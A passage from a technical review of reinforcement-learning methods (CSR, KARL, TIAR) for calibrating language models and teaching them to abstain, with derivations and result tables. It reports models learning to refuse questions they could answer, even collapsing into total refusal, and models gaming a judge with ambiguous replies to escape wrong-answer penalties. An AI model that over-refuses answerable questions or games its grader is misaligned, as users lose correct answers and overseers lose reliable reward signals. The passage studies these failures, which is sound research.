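The choice of model also matters. Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting gave lasting gains only for Qwen models with extra training in maths. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct became less accurate at maths while its reward rose. For that model, Zhang, Yao and colleagues found a small improvement on MATH-500, from 47.0% to 51.0%, and Liao and colleagues found a large one, from 43.9% to 61.6%. Liao and colleagues trained on the test problems, which probably explains some of the difference.

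Rahman and colleagues attribute the failures partly to reasoning that doesn't support the final answer. The "0" answers are an extreme example. Majority voting began to help a base Llama model after they trained it to imitate worked solutions with the full reasoning, but not after they trained it on the same problems without the reasoning. The gains were largest when they also trained the model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text beforehand.

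They also tested fixed wrong labels by replacing the correct answers to a share of the questions with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. Qwen models still improved in maths and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. This suggests that wrong labels are less dangerous than labels that change with the model, such as a majority vote, which can drift towards "0".

Once "0" starts winning votes on many questions, the errors all push in the same direction, and a larger batch no longer cancels them. The same would happen with "I don't know".

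## Making agreement track correctness

Majority voting and EMPO strengthen agreement whether the shared answer is right or wrong. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), which uses an answer key to reward right answers for matching the others in their group and wrong answers for differing from them. The trained model's answers are meant to vary when it is wrong, so that anyone who samples several can see the uncertainty. The model doesn't state a confidence or mark any answer "unsure".

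Agreement may already roughly track correctness in models that have only been pretrained. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that agreement among these models' sampled answers was well calibrated in nearly every test, even for models with under a billion parameters, as long as they answered without reasoning first. Tuning with rewards made models overconfident. CSR starts from instruction-tuned models, so it partly restores calibration that was lost in earlier tuning.

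### A reward for each pair of answers

A judge model, GPT-4.1 nano, makes two kinds of decision. It compares each answer j with the key, which gives Q_j = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It also compares every pair of answers in the group, which gives s_ji = 1 if answers j and i have the same meaning and 0 if not. The calibration reward for answer j in a group of G is

r_cal(j) = −[1/(G − 1)] × Σ CE(s_ji, Q_j), summed over all i ≠ j

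where CE is the cross-entropy, −Q ln s − (1 − Q) ln(1 − s). It is zero when s and Q are equal. When they differ it is infinite, because it contains the logarithm of zero, so the researchers clip s to lie between 0.000001 and 0.999999. A mismatch then costs 13.8. For training they also rescale the reward to run from 0 to 1, which removes the clipping constant and leaves a simple rule:

- A right answer earns the share of the other answers that match it.
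- A wrong answer earns the share of the other answers that differ from it.

If all ten answers in the group with clusters of 6, 3 and 1 are right, CSR gives the same advantages as EMPO (+0.78, −0.89 and −2.00). If all ten are wrong, the signs flip. A model trained with an ordinary correctness reward learns nothing from an all-wrong group, whereas CSR still trains it away from the most common wrong answer.

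CSR can't directly correct an error that the model repeats in every sample, because ten identical wrong answers all earn zero. Semantic entropy also misses these self-consistent errors.

CSR penalises wrong agreement, unlike a related design in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026). That design gives right answers a bonus when their reasoning resembles that of other samples, but gives wrong answers no agreement reward.

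### Why the calibration reward fails alone

Let α be the share of right answers in a group. The average calibration reward is

α × (mean agreement of right answers) + (1 − α) × (1 − mean agreement of wrong answers)

When α is near 0, the second term dominates, and the model does best by scattering its answers. When α is near 1, the first term dominates, and it does best by repeating one answer. Suppose all ten answers are right, but seven say "1998" and three say "1 October 1998", and the judge treats these as different. The seven earn 6/9 each and the three earn 2/9, so training discards the more precise date. Neither extreme of α directly rewards replacing a wrong answer with a right one, as Yu, Niu and colleagues point out.

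The formula has a worse consequence under GRPO. If c answers are right, each of them can match at most c − 1 others, while each wrong answer differs from at least the c right ones. Every wrong answer therefore earns more than every right answer in any group that contains both, even when nine out of ten are right. (This assumes that the judge never matches a right answer with a wrong one.)

CSR avoids this by adding the correctness reward:

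r = Q + λ × r_cal

The table shows the familiar group again, this time with the cluster of three right. The last column uses λ = 1.

| Cluster | Calibration reward | Advantage, calibration alone | Advantage, both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, wrong | 0.44 | +0.05 | −0.80 |
| 3, right | 0.22 | −0.99 | +1.36 |
| 1, wrong | 1.00 | +2.65 | +0.74 |

With both rewards, the right answers gain the most probability and the wrong majority answer becomes less likely. The lone wrong answer also becomes more likely, because the method makes the model less likely to repeat a particular mistake and some of that probability goes to other mistakes.

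An experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles, supports the need for both parts. When the model was trained on the calibration reward alone, its accuracy fell from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 questions. Its AUROC swung between 0.84 and 0.99, but these figures mean little because so few right answers were left to rank. Training on correctness alone raised accuracy to 31% and AUROC to 0.81. CSR reached 27% accuracy, about two thirds of the accuracy gain from correctness training, and ranked answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.91. FiSCoRe also needed its correctness reward to keep the model attempting answers, though its flag reward was quite different from the calibration reward.

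### The rising weight

The weight λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training, along an S-shaped curve. The low starting value protects rare right answers. In a group of eight with one right answer and seven different wrong ones, the right answer matches no other answer, so it earns 1 in total, and each wrong answer earns λ. The right answer earns more than the wrong ones only while λ is below 1.

This switch is abrupt because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The right answer's advantage drops from +2.65 to −2.65 as λ goes from slightly below 1 to slightly above it. At the final weight of 1.2, a right answer outranks an isolated wrong one only if at least two other answers in the group of eight match it.

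The schedule is based on the reasoning that isolated right answers are common early in training, when accuracy is low. But λ passes 1 halfway through training, and Llama was still right only 27% of the time at the end. Many questions probably still had just one or two right answers among eight when the weighting began to disfavor such answers. The schedule depends on the training step, but it should depend on how hard each question is.

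Results on a larger model fit this worry. With Qwen3-14B, the original schedule reduced calibration error further but also lowered accuracy, so the researchers used weights from 0.5 to 0.7 instead. In that range, every right answer outranks every wrong one. They kept the original schedule for Qwen3-32B, which lost little accuracy compared with correctness training.

The shape of the curve seems to matter much less. On HotpotQA with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the final calibration error was 0.115 with the S-shaped curve, 0.118 with a constant weight of 1 and 0.125 with a straight line. A constant weight below 1 would be simpler and, by the argument above, safer for accuracy.

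### Accuracy and calibration on four question sets

Yu, Niu and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They trained each model for one epoch on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, sampling eight answers per question. They then tested each model on 1,000 other HotpotQA questions and 1,000 questions from each of three datasets it had not trained on: TriviaQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. MS MARCO consists of web searches whose answers are often full sentences. The models had to answer all questions from memory.

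To measure calibration error, the researchers sample 16 answers and convert their semantic entropy into a confidence, e^(−SE), which is 1 when all the answers agree and 0.5 when they split evenly between two. The group with clusters of 6, 3 and 1 would have a confidence of 0.41.

They compared CSR with the untrained model, ordinary correctness training, and two methods that train a model to state a numerical confidence and reward it when that confidence matches the outcome. These are Rewarding Doubt (RD) and RLCR, which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The table gives calibration error, then AUROC, each averaged over the four question sets.

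| | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.173 / 0.747 | 0.259 / 0.788 | 0.201 / 0.743 |
| Correctness training | 0.186 / 0.767 | 0.258 / 0.782 | 0.206 / 0.748 |
| RD | 0.197 / 0.777 | 0.122 / 0.760 | 0.133 / 0.802 |
| RLCR | 0.163 / 0.702 | 0.199 / 0.703 | 0.184 / 0.675 |
| CSR | 0.108 / 0.834 | 0.111 / 0.868 | 0.130 / 0.805 |

CSR is best in every column, though only just ahead of RD on Mistral. For Llama on HotpotQA, calibration error fell from 0.295 to 0.098 with CSR, compared with 0.257 after correctness training. CSR's accuracy was lower, at 27.0% against 30.8% for correctness training. That was the widest accuracy gap of the three models. Averaged over all four question sets, CSR stayed within 2 points of correctness training's accuracy on each model.

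One question shows where the improvement comes from. When asked who said that one man's vulgarity is another's lyric, the untrained Llama answered George Carlin in 10 of 16 samples. After correctness training, it answered George Carlin all 16 times, so its confidence was 1. After CSR, it answered George Carlin five times and otherwise gave Oscar Wilde, H.L. Mencken and others, so its confidence was 0.11. None of the three models answered correctly (Justice Harlan) in any sample.

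CSR does lose some individual comparisons:

| Model and question set | Measure | CSR | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MS MARCO | Calibration error | 0.156 | RD, 0.101 |
| Mistral, MS MARCO | Calibration error | 0.251 | RD, 0.188 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | Calibration error | 0.075 | RLCR, 0.061 |
| Mistral, HotpotQA | AUROC | 0.871 | RD, 0.907 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | AUROC | 0.761 | RD, 0.790 |

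The two AUROC losses may make RD look better than it is. Its Mistral model declined to answer 34.5% of the questions in HotpotQA and 27.6% of those in Natural Questions. The evaluation counts those refusals as wrong answers, and a refusal with a stated confidence of 0 is very easy to rank below a right answer.

Other details of the comparison favour CSR. RLCR trains with the relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt, sometimes with a few removed, but here it had to answer without them. When Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on HotpotQA with passages, they measured a calibration error of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%. The stated-confidence methods also gave one answer per question, while CSR had 16. The AUROC calculation counts a question as right if at least half of its 16 answers are right, so those questions are guaranteed a fair amount of agreement. The comparisons with the untrained model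 and with correctness training avoid these problems because all three use the same procedure.

CSR's lead over correctness training nearly disappeared when Yu, Niu and colleagues supplied the passages in both training and testing. For Qwen, averaged over HotpotQA and two similar sets, calibration error was 0.085 with CSR and 0.094 with correctness training, and AUROC was 0.789 and 0.780, respectively. They ran each training setup once and report no error bars, so differences this small could be noise. CSR seems to help mainly when a model has to answer from memory.

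A developer who only wants calibrated numbers may not need to retrain the model. The researchers also fitted a random-forest classifier that predicts correctness from how similar the sampled answers are and how probable the model found them. With this classifier, the untrained Llama had an average calibration error of 0.029, slightly better than the CSR-trained model's 0.031. But fitting the classifier requires known answers to questions like those in the test. The CSR-trained model was also still better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.792 compared with 0.750 for the untrained model. Abstention depends on this ranking, so it is the stronger reason to use CSR.

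### Abstaining by an entropy cut-off

After CSR training, a user can make the model abstain by sampling several answers and discarding them if their semantic entropy is above a chosen cut-off. The user can change this cut-off without retraining the model, unlike the threshold built into FiSCoRe. CSR itself does not train the model to abstain, and Yu, Niu and colleagues do not claim that it improves refusals.

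The procedure works with any model that gives varied answers. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* tested it on GPT-4o, which answered 706 questions about medical images 15 times each. Before filtering, its accuracy was 51.7%. Rejecting every question with an entropy above 0.3 raised accuracy to 76.3% on the remaining 334 questions. With natural logarithms, this cut-off allows one of the 15 answers to differ from the rest, but not two. The filter also rejected about 110 questions that the model had answered correctly, roughly 30% of its abstentions.

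Phillips and colleagues use questions with known answers to choose a cut-off for a target error rate. They pick the loosest cut-off that keeps the error rate among answered questions within the target. For strict targets, the error rate on new questions can still exceed the target. With Ministral-8B on biomedical questions, it stayed well above the target because some wrong answers had almost no entropy.

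CSR makes agreement on wrong answers rarer before anyone applies a cut-off. With Qwen on TriviaQA, a cut-off that accepted 10% of wrong answers accepted about 70% of correct ones after CSR, compared with below 40% for every other method. On MS MARCO, CSR was still overconfident where its confidence was highest, so a strict cut-off would remain unreliable there.

How much a user gains overall depends on accuracy as well as ranking. One way to combine them is to average the share of retained questions that the model gets right over every possible cut-off:

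| | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.569 | 0.499 | 0.576 |
| Correctness training | 0.622 | 0.507 | 0.599 |
| CSR | 0.636 | 0.555 | 0.639 |

The improvement over correctness training is 4 to 5 points for Qwen and Mistral but only 1.4 for Llama. On HotpotQA, Llama scored 0.506 with CSR and 0.502 with correctness training, so CSR's much better ranking barely made up for its lower accuracy. On MS MARCO, Llama did slightly worse with CSR than with correctness training. A Llama user might reasonably prefer correctness training, which is simpler.

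The cut-off requires repeated sampling, which takes a modest number of tokens when answers are short. With 16 samples, the CSR-trained Qwen used about 199 tokens per question, including the prompt, against 641 for RLCR, which answers once but writes out its reasoning and uncertainty. On Llama and Mistral, RLCR used only 15 to 18% more tokens than CSR, and RD, which gives one short answer, used fewer than either. If answers ran to several paragraphs, sampling 16 of them would take far more tokens than writing one with a stated confidence.

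These counts leave out the judge. Comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 120 calls to another model for each question. Several things reduce this:

- The clustering procedure of Farquhar and colleagues needs just 15 comparisons when all 16 answers match.
- Eight samples need at most 28 comparisons, and for Llama on HotpotQA, CSR's AUROC with eight was still about 0.90. The untrained model reached only 0.74 with 32.
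- A simple measure of word overlap can replace the judge. In training and testing, it changed average calibration error by less than 0.01 but lowered average AUROC by 0.02 to 0.06. The largest losses were on MS MARCO, where paraphrased sentences share few words.

### What happens to "I don't know"

CSR's reward has no separate value for a refusal. The formula implies that if the judge compares "I don't know" with the answer key and marks it wrong, CSR penalises matching refusals just as it penalises matching wrong answers.

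In a group of eight with three refusals and five different wrong answers, each refusal gets an advantage of −1.29 and each answer +0.77. Under EMPO the same group gave the opposite signs. Refusals also lose to five matching right answers. They gain only when a larger number of samples share a wrong answer, because then the refusals are the less common mistake. Refusal therefore can't spread from question to question as it could under a plain reward for agreement. It also can't become the model's normal response to questions it doesn't know, which is where a developer would want it. (If every sample is a refusal, all the rewards are zero and nothing changes.)

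The measured refusal rates fit the deduction. The untrained Llama refused in 12.6% of its HotpotQA samples. Correctness training, which also gives no reward for a refusal, lowered that to 5.3%, and CSR lowered it to 0.1%. The other two models rarely refused even before training, so only Llama provides a meaningful test of the deduction.

A model trained this way keeps guessing even on questions it can't answer. When asked to name a memorial park in North Omaha that has a baseball park, the CSR-trained Llama proposed Fontenelle Park, Bemis Park, Miller Park and several that may not exist. All 16 answers were wrong and none expressed any doubt. A user who samples all 16 gets a confidence of 0.105 and can discard them, but a user who samples only one has no sign that it is unreliable.

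## Why models stop answering when wrong answers are penalised

CSR drove refusals almost to zero because its reward scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Chow's rule suggests a remedy, which is to penalise wrong answers and score refusals at zero. But models trained this way can start refusing questions they could answer correctly, and some end up refusing everything.

The documented cases come from methods that grade answers against an answer key, not by how well they agree with each other. They are still relevant to consistency-based rewards, because a GRPO update depends only on how the rewards within a group compare, not on how they were assigned. If a model can refuse, and refusing gets a higher reward than a typical answer, the update pushes it towards refusing. This happens with an error penalty whenever the typical answer is wrong, and it would happen with EMPO on questions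 where refusals agree with each other but answers vary.

### The abstention trap

*KARL* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions, sampling eight answers per question. It first tried the fixed reward that *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) had used with some success, which gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, refusals multiplied and accuracy fell, which *KARL* calls the "abstention trap".

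They traced the models' refusals to the make-up of the groups of sampled responses. A group affects how often the model refuses only if it contains both refusals and answers. When they sampled from the two models on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, most such groups contained no right answer.

In such a group a refusal always gains. Take seven wrong answers and one refusal, with a penalty of λ for each wrong answer. The mean reward is −7λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8, so the refusal's advantage is

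(7λ/8) / (λ√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

and each wrong answer's advantage is −0.38. The penalty cancels out. A penalty of 0.01 favours the refusal exactly as strongly as a penalty of 100, so choosing a milder one would not weaken the push from these groups.

Training can still push the model towards refusing when one of its answers is right. With one right answer, six wrong ones, one refusal and a penalty of 1, the right answer's advantage is +2.33, the refusal's is +0.90 and each wrong answer's is −0.54. At this penalty, the refusal's advantage is negative only when right answers outnumber wrong ones. Before training, Llama got 38.7% of the Natural Questions test set right and 55.3% wrong, so the penalty favoured refusing from the start.

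The reward sets a threshold of 50% accuracy, and the model was below it, so refusing to answer would be the intended behaviour if the model's accuracy were fixed. But training could raise its accuracy. Llama reached 56.3% when Gao and colleagues trained it with an ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that learns to refuse in its first few training steps stops making the attempts from which it would have improved.

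The damage depended on the batch size. Accuracy dropped early with batches of 64, 128 and 256 questions, but with 64 the model soon refused every question and stopped learning.

### KARL's two stages

KARL's reward depends on whether any of the eight samples is right:

| Group | Right answer | Wrong answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No right answer | – | −1 | +1 |

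Because the trainer makes this check on fresh samples at every step, the reward changes as the model learns. Refusing the same question can be rewarded early in training and penalised later.

Training has two stages of equal length. In the first, half the questions use KARL's reward and the other half use the ordinary reward of 1 or 0. Under the ordinary reward, wrong answers and refusals both score 0, so a group of only these produces no update. In the second stage, every question uses KARL's reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into refusals.

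The table gives the results on Natural Questions as percentages of all questions:

| | Llama: right | Abstained | Wrong | Qwen: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 |

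Qwen lost about half of the right answers it gave before training when it was trained with the three-way reward. KARL kept them all, added a few, and cut errors by nearly half.

Whether KARL is better overall than the three-way reward depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. Per 100 questions, KARL gave Llama 7.8 more right answers and 5.2 more wrong ones, and gave Qwen 14.4 more right answers and 19.1 more wrong ones. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, KARL scores higher for Llama (26.0 against 23.4) and lower for Qwen (2.1 against 6.8). Gao and colleagues report that KARL leads for both models, but they use the combined measure from the RLKF paper, which can score wrong guesses above abstentions.

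Qwen's extra errors probably follow from KARL's lenient test of what a model knows. If the model gets a question right once in twelve attempts, eight attempts have an even chance of including a right answer. When they do, KARL penalises refusals on a question that the model nearly always gets wrong.

The changing reward does less than the first stage to prevent excessive abstention. In the group of seven wrong answers and one refusal, KARL gives +1 for the refusal and −1 for each wrong answer, so the refusal's advantage is still √7. When Gao and colleagues used KARL's reward on every question from the start, Llama got 36.0% right and abstained on 50.0%, almost the same as with the fixed reward. So it was the questions on which refusing received no extra reward that kept the model from abstaining too much.

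Overdoing the first stage causes the opposite failure, in which the model stops abstaining. When every question in that stage used the ordinary reward, refusals disappeared from the samples, and the second stage could not bring them back because there were none left to reward. The final model abstained on 0.0% of questions.

The choice of training questions can have the same effect. When Llama was trained only on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, it abstained on 0.5% of the test set and got 51.0% wrong. An and Xu removed easy questions from FiSCoRe's training data for much the same reason. Training on questions that Llama got right only 10% of the time gave nearly the same results as training on the standard set.

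Refusals also spread to other tasks. After training on Natural Questions with the three-way reward, Llama's accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, fell from 64.3% to 53.4%, and it abstained on 28.1% of the problems. With KARL, its accuracy was 62.5%.

Gao and colleagues also found that models could exploit a reward with separate values for right answers, wrong answers and refusals. When a judge model alone sorted replies into these three groups, training encouraged ambiguous replies. The judge could count such a reply as right if it contained the correct answer and as a refusal otherwise, so the model avoided the penalty for wrong answers either way. The researchers therefore first search each reply for phrases such as "I don't know" and send only the remaining replies to the judge.

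### TIAR's adjustment

*TIAR* keeps the fixed three-way reward but adds 1 − 2p̂ to each refusal's advantage, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers in the group that are right. With seven wrong answers and one refusal, this raises the refusal's advantage from 2.65 to 3.65. With six right answers, one wrong one and one refusal, it lowers it from −0.90 to −1.61. The threshold stays at 50%, but training encourages refusal more strongly below it and discourages refusal more strongly above it.

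The trainer makes this change after normalising the rewards. Applying it to the rewards before normalising would raise the group's mean reward on hard questions and so reduce the advantage of the rare right answers. A version that did this lost 0.76 points of accuracy.

The adjustment strengthens the push in the same groups that Gao and colleagues blame for the trap, so it offers no protection there. Its benefit elsewhere is hard to establish. On AbstentionBench, a collection of tests of when models should decline, TIAR beat the unadjusted reward in abstention F1 on 17 of 31 datasets, with nearly the same average accuracy (72.6% against 72.7%). Each result comes from a single training run. Applying the adjustment at 30% strength gave worse results than leaving it out or applying it in full. The paper attributes this to unstable training, but ordinary variation between runs would explain it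 just as well.

### Why the KL penalty does not bring answers back

A model that refuses everything learns nothing from its reward. Che and colleagues show that the KL penalty's pull towards the reference model, which did answer, fades together with the reward signal, so a developer can't count on the penalty to make the model answer again.

They treat the choice between answering and refusing as a gate. The model answers with probability σ(v), where v is the log-odds of answering and σ is the logistic function. If m is the expected score for answering, a small change in v changes the model's expected score at the rate

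σ′(v) × m

and changes the KL divergence from the reference model at the rate

σ′(v) × (v − v₀)

where v₀ is the reference model's log-odds of answering. Both rates contain the factor σ′(v), which is the probability of answering times the probability of refusing. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time.

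The distance v − v₀ grows as the model moves away from the reference, but too slowly to compensate. If the reference model answers 88% of the time, the pull back towards it is more than 300 times weaker when the trained model answers 0.01% of the time than when it answers 10%.

The KL penalty used in standard training averages over the trained model's outputs, and it fades as answers disappear. A bonus for varied output fades in the same way. A KL penalty in the opposite direction, which averages over the reference model's outputs, grows without limit as answers disappear, so it would keep the answer rate above a minimum.

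Fading alone doesn't make a model refuse questions it can answer. The factor σ′(v) is never negative, so it slows the movement without reversing it. If each question had its own gate, questions with a positive expected score would still drift towards answering, and the model would approximately follow Chow's rule. Che and colleagues identify three conditions that the collapse requires:

- Answering every question loses score on average, which means that mean accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ).
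- The questions share a bounded readout, a common signal of limited range that decides whether to answer. Learning to refuse hard questions then lowers the chance of answering easy ones.
- Refusing is an action the model can take during training. (Their remedy is to remove this option and apply the threshold only when the model is in use.)

A simulation illustrates the first condition. Each question had either a 90% or a 20% chance of being answered correctly, and mean accuracy was 55%. With a penalty of 4.5, which sets the threshold at 82%, the best policy given a strong confidence signal answered 46.9% of the questions, but the trained policy answered none. With a penalty of 1, the threshold was 50%, so answering every question raised the score on average, and the policy did not collapse.

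The first condition is easy to meet on hard factual questions. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark on which at least 33 of more than 36 leading models scored below zero when wrong answers carried a penalty of 1.

A collapse is also hard to spot from average reward, the measure developers usually watch. The reward starts below zero, because the model is penalised for wrong answers, and rises towards zero as the model stops answering. Its distance from zero shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, so the curve looks like steady learning. Developers have to plot coverage as well to tell learning from collapse.

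### How normalisation moves the threshold

GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes a separate problem when answers are rare. In a group of eight responses with seven refusals and one answer, the answer's advantage is +√7 if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong. The size of the penalty cancels out, as it did with seven wrong answers and one refusal.

If the model is right with probability q when it answers, the average push towards answering is therefore proportional to

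q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

which is positive when q is above 1/2. With a penalty of 4.5, the developer wants the model to answer only above 82%. On questions where it would be right between 50% and 82% of the time, training instead encourages it to answer, as long as answers are rare.

Once answers are common enough for several to appear in a group, the size of the penalty matters again and pushes the answer rate back down. Che and colleagues predict that the model's answer rate on these questions settles on the order of 1/G, where G is the group size. If so, doubling the group size would change how often the model abstains, but changing the penalty would have little effect.

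Part of this was checked on a frozen language model by training only a four-parameter layer that decides whether to answer. When answers were rare, the push was the same for penalties of 1, 4 and 9. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 lowered the answer rate below which the penalty made no difference by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

Some training recipes discard groups in which all rewards are equal and sample new ones, so that every step provides a learning signal. Che and colleagues prove that this does not prevent the collapse. For a given number of sampled answers, the expected update from the reward is the same with or without this resampling, but the KL penalty is weaker because it applies once per training step and each step uses more samples.

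### Easy questions go silent

Che and colleagues then trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions. They restricted the model's first token to two options, one that leads to an answer and one that refuses, so they could directly read the probability that the model would answer. The training set mixed questions the model usually got right with questions it usually got wrong, in proportions that made answering everything a losing strategy. They did not divide by the standard deviation, so normalisation can't have caused what followed.

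On 500 other questions that the model could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. This happened in all three runs.

Throughout training, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer. Nearly every refusal therefore withheld a right answer, which makes this an extreme case of over-abstention.

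A control run shows that the model learned to refuse on hard questions and carried this over to easy ones. The researchers removed the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions and kept everything else the same, including the KL penalty on those questions and the random draws. The median probability of answering the 500 questions stayed at 1.000.

At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was 0 and the gradient of the KL penalty on the gate was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which matches the theory's prediction that both would vanish. In the control, the reward gradient at the same step was 108.

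A single run with Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed but later recovered. This model refused more often from the start, and when refusing was an option, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its probability of answering fell to around 0.0001 by step 10 and stayed there for roughly 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900, the probability rose again, reaching a median of 1.0 but a mean of only 0.65, so the model still refused many questions it could have answered.

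The recovery agrees with the theory, in which total refusal is a long plateau that a model can leave. But it would rarely help in practice because training runs are short. KARL's 19,200 training questions last for 300 steps at a batch size of 64, and TIAR's runs lasted 20 steps.

These experiments were designed to meet the three conditions, and a choice between two first tokens is closer to the gate in the theory than ordinary refusals are. They show that the collapse can happen in a real language model, but they provide little evidence about how often it happens in normal training.

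### How large a penalty is too large?

Bottman and Oblomkov tested a more ordinary form of refusal in November 2026. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve GSM8K word problems and finish with either a number or "I don't know". Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. Chow's rule then puts the break-even penalty at 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps with penalties on both sides of this value, again without dividing by the standard deviation:

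| Penalty | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

The model abstained on 2% of problems before training, so the first two penalties changed almost nothing. The largest penalty caused a collapse in which the model refused even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training, even though answering them should have earned more reward than refusing at any of these penalties. This suggests that refusals can spread from hard problems to easy ones without a special first token.

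The result was less expected at the penalty of 2.93, where the model kept answering even though this initially lowered its score on average. Its accuracy started at 70.1%, below the required 75%, but its accuracy when it answered rose above 75% within 40 steps. The first condition for collapse therefore stopped holding before answers had become rare. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between the model improving and its attempts disappearing. At the penalty of 9.38, accuracy reached 77% in one run and 80% in the other, far short of the required 90%, and the model stopped answering.

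Most of the gain in accuracy on answered problems at a penalty of 2.93 was probably a real improvement, rather than a result of skipping hard problems. With the smallest penalty, the model skipped almost no problems, yet accuracy still rose from 71% to 79% in one run and from 73% to 79% in the other. The model was also fairly selective at 2.93, refusing 11% of the problems it had originally solved in at most five of eight attempts and 1% of the others.

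Only one run used the penalty of 2.93, but another task provides better evidence for the race. In a set of logic puzzles, a model could claim without proof that a statement followed from given facts, which always earned some reward, or try to show that it did not, which earned more but only if a checker accepted the evidence. The unproved claim corresponds to refusing to answer. Nine pairs of runs started below the break-even point. In each pair, one run used the checker and the other rewarded attempts at random, at the model's original success rate, so improving did not increase the reward. The model kept making attempts in five of the nine runs with the checker and in none of the nine with random rewards.

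This also supports raising accuracy before making refusal attractive, as KARL does. On a harder version of the puzzles, models trained from the start at a payoff slightly below break-even dropped to attempting 4% to 15% of the relevant puzzles, then recovered to 20% to 47% by the end. When a first phase paid only for answers with valid evidence, the models then kept attempting at least 67% of those puzzles in all three runs. Bottman and Oblomkov did not try such a schedule on abstention itself.

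### Successes with the same reward

The fixed three-way reward does not always lead to a trap. Wei and colleagues used it on the same two models as Gao and colleagues. The table gives their results on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt:

| CRAG | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Right minus wrong, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 48.8% → 56.6% | 43.5% → 19.4% | +5.3 |
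| Qwen, with documents | 49.0% → 50.4% | 38.4% → 17.3% | +10.6 |
| Llama, without | 40.1% → 38.7% | 44.5% → 16.3% | −4.4 |
| Qwen, without | 30.6% → 24.9% | 48.1% → 8.7% | −17.4 |

With documents, both models made less than half as many errors as before and gave more right answers. Without documents, Llama gave only slightly fewer right answers, while Qwen gave nearly a fifth fewer right answers and over four fifths fewer wrong ones.

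Wei and colleagues also found that the share of refusals rose during training in groups that contained only wrong answers and refusals, and fell in groups with refusals and at least one right answer. Under the same pressure that Gao and colleagues call a trap, the model here learned which questions to refuse.

Che and colleagues offer three reasons why these results, and those of *TIAR*, don't contradict their theory. First, both methods use a penalty of 1, so the intended threshold is already 1/2, the value normalisation would move it to. Second, their training questions were selected or supplied with documents, so they may not meet the condition that answering everything loses score. Third, average reward also rises during a collapse, so a rising average would not be evidence against one.

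The second reason fits the results with documents. Before training, the average score with documents was positive at a penalty of 1 (last column of the table, per 100 questions). If the training questions resembled the test questions, answering gained points on average, so the theory predicts no collapse.

It doesn't fit the results without documents, where both models started below zero. They became much more cautious, but Llama still answered 55% of the questions and Qwen 34%. The third reason doesn't explain these results either, because Wei and colleagues report right answers and errors separately instead of relying on the average reward. The most likely explanation is that real models only partly meet the second condition. Different questions use most of the same weights, but a model can still learn to treat hard and easy questions differently, and can become more accurate as it does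 so.

Small differences in training may then determine how often a model abstains. On Natural Questions without documents, Wei and colleagues' Llama answered 43.8% of questions correctly and abstained on 25.3%. Gao and colleagues trained the same starting model with the same reward, but theirs answered 34.9% correctly and abstained on 53.6%.

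## Reporting a confidence and abstaining only at use

If training doesn't offer refusal as an option, the model can't learn to refuse instead of answering. It answers every question and attaches a confidence, and the user discards answers whose confidence falls below a cut-off. Chow's rule gives the cut-off for each user's penalty for errors, so users with different penalties can share one model, whereas FiSCoRe would need retraining for each cut-off.

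Abstaining at use works only if the reported confidence is accurate on average and tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The confidence can be trained to match the agreement between sampled answers, or to match correctness directly.

### From disagreement to a stated number

In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (March 2026), Jenane, Walha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state the probability that its answer is wrong. They derived the training target from disagreement between sampled answers.

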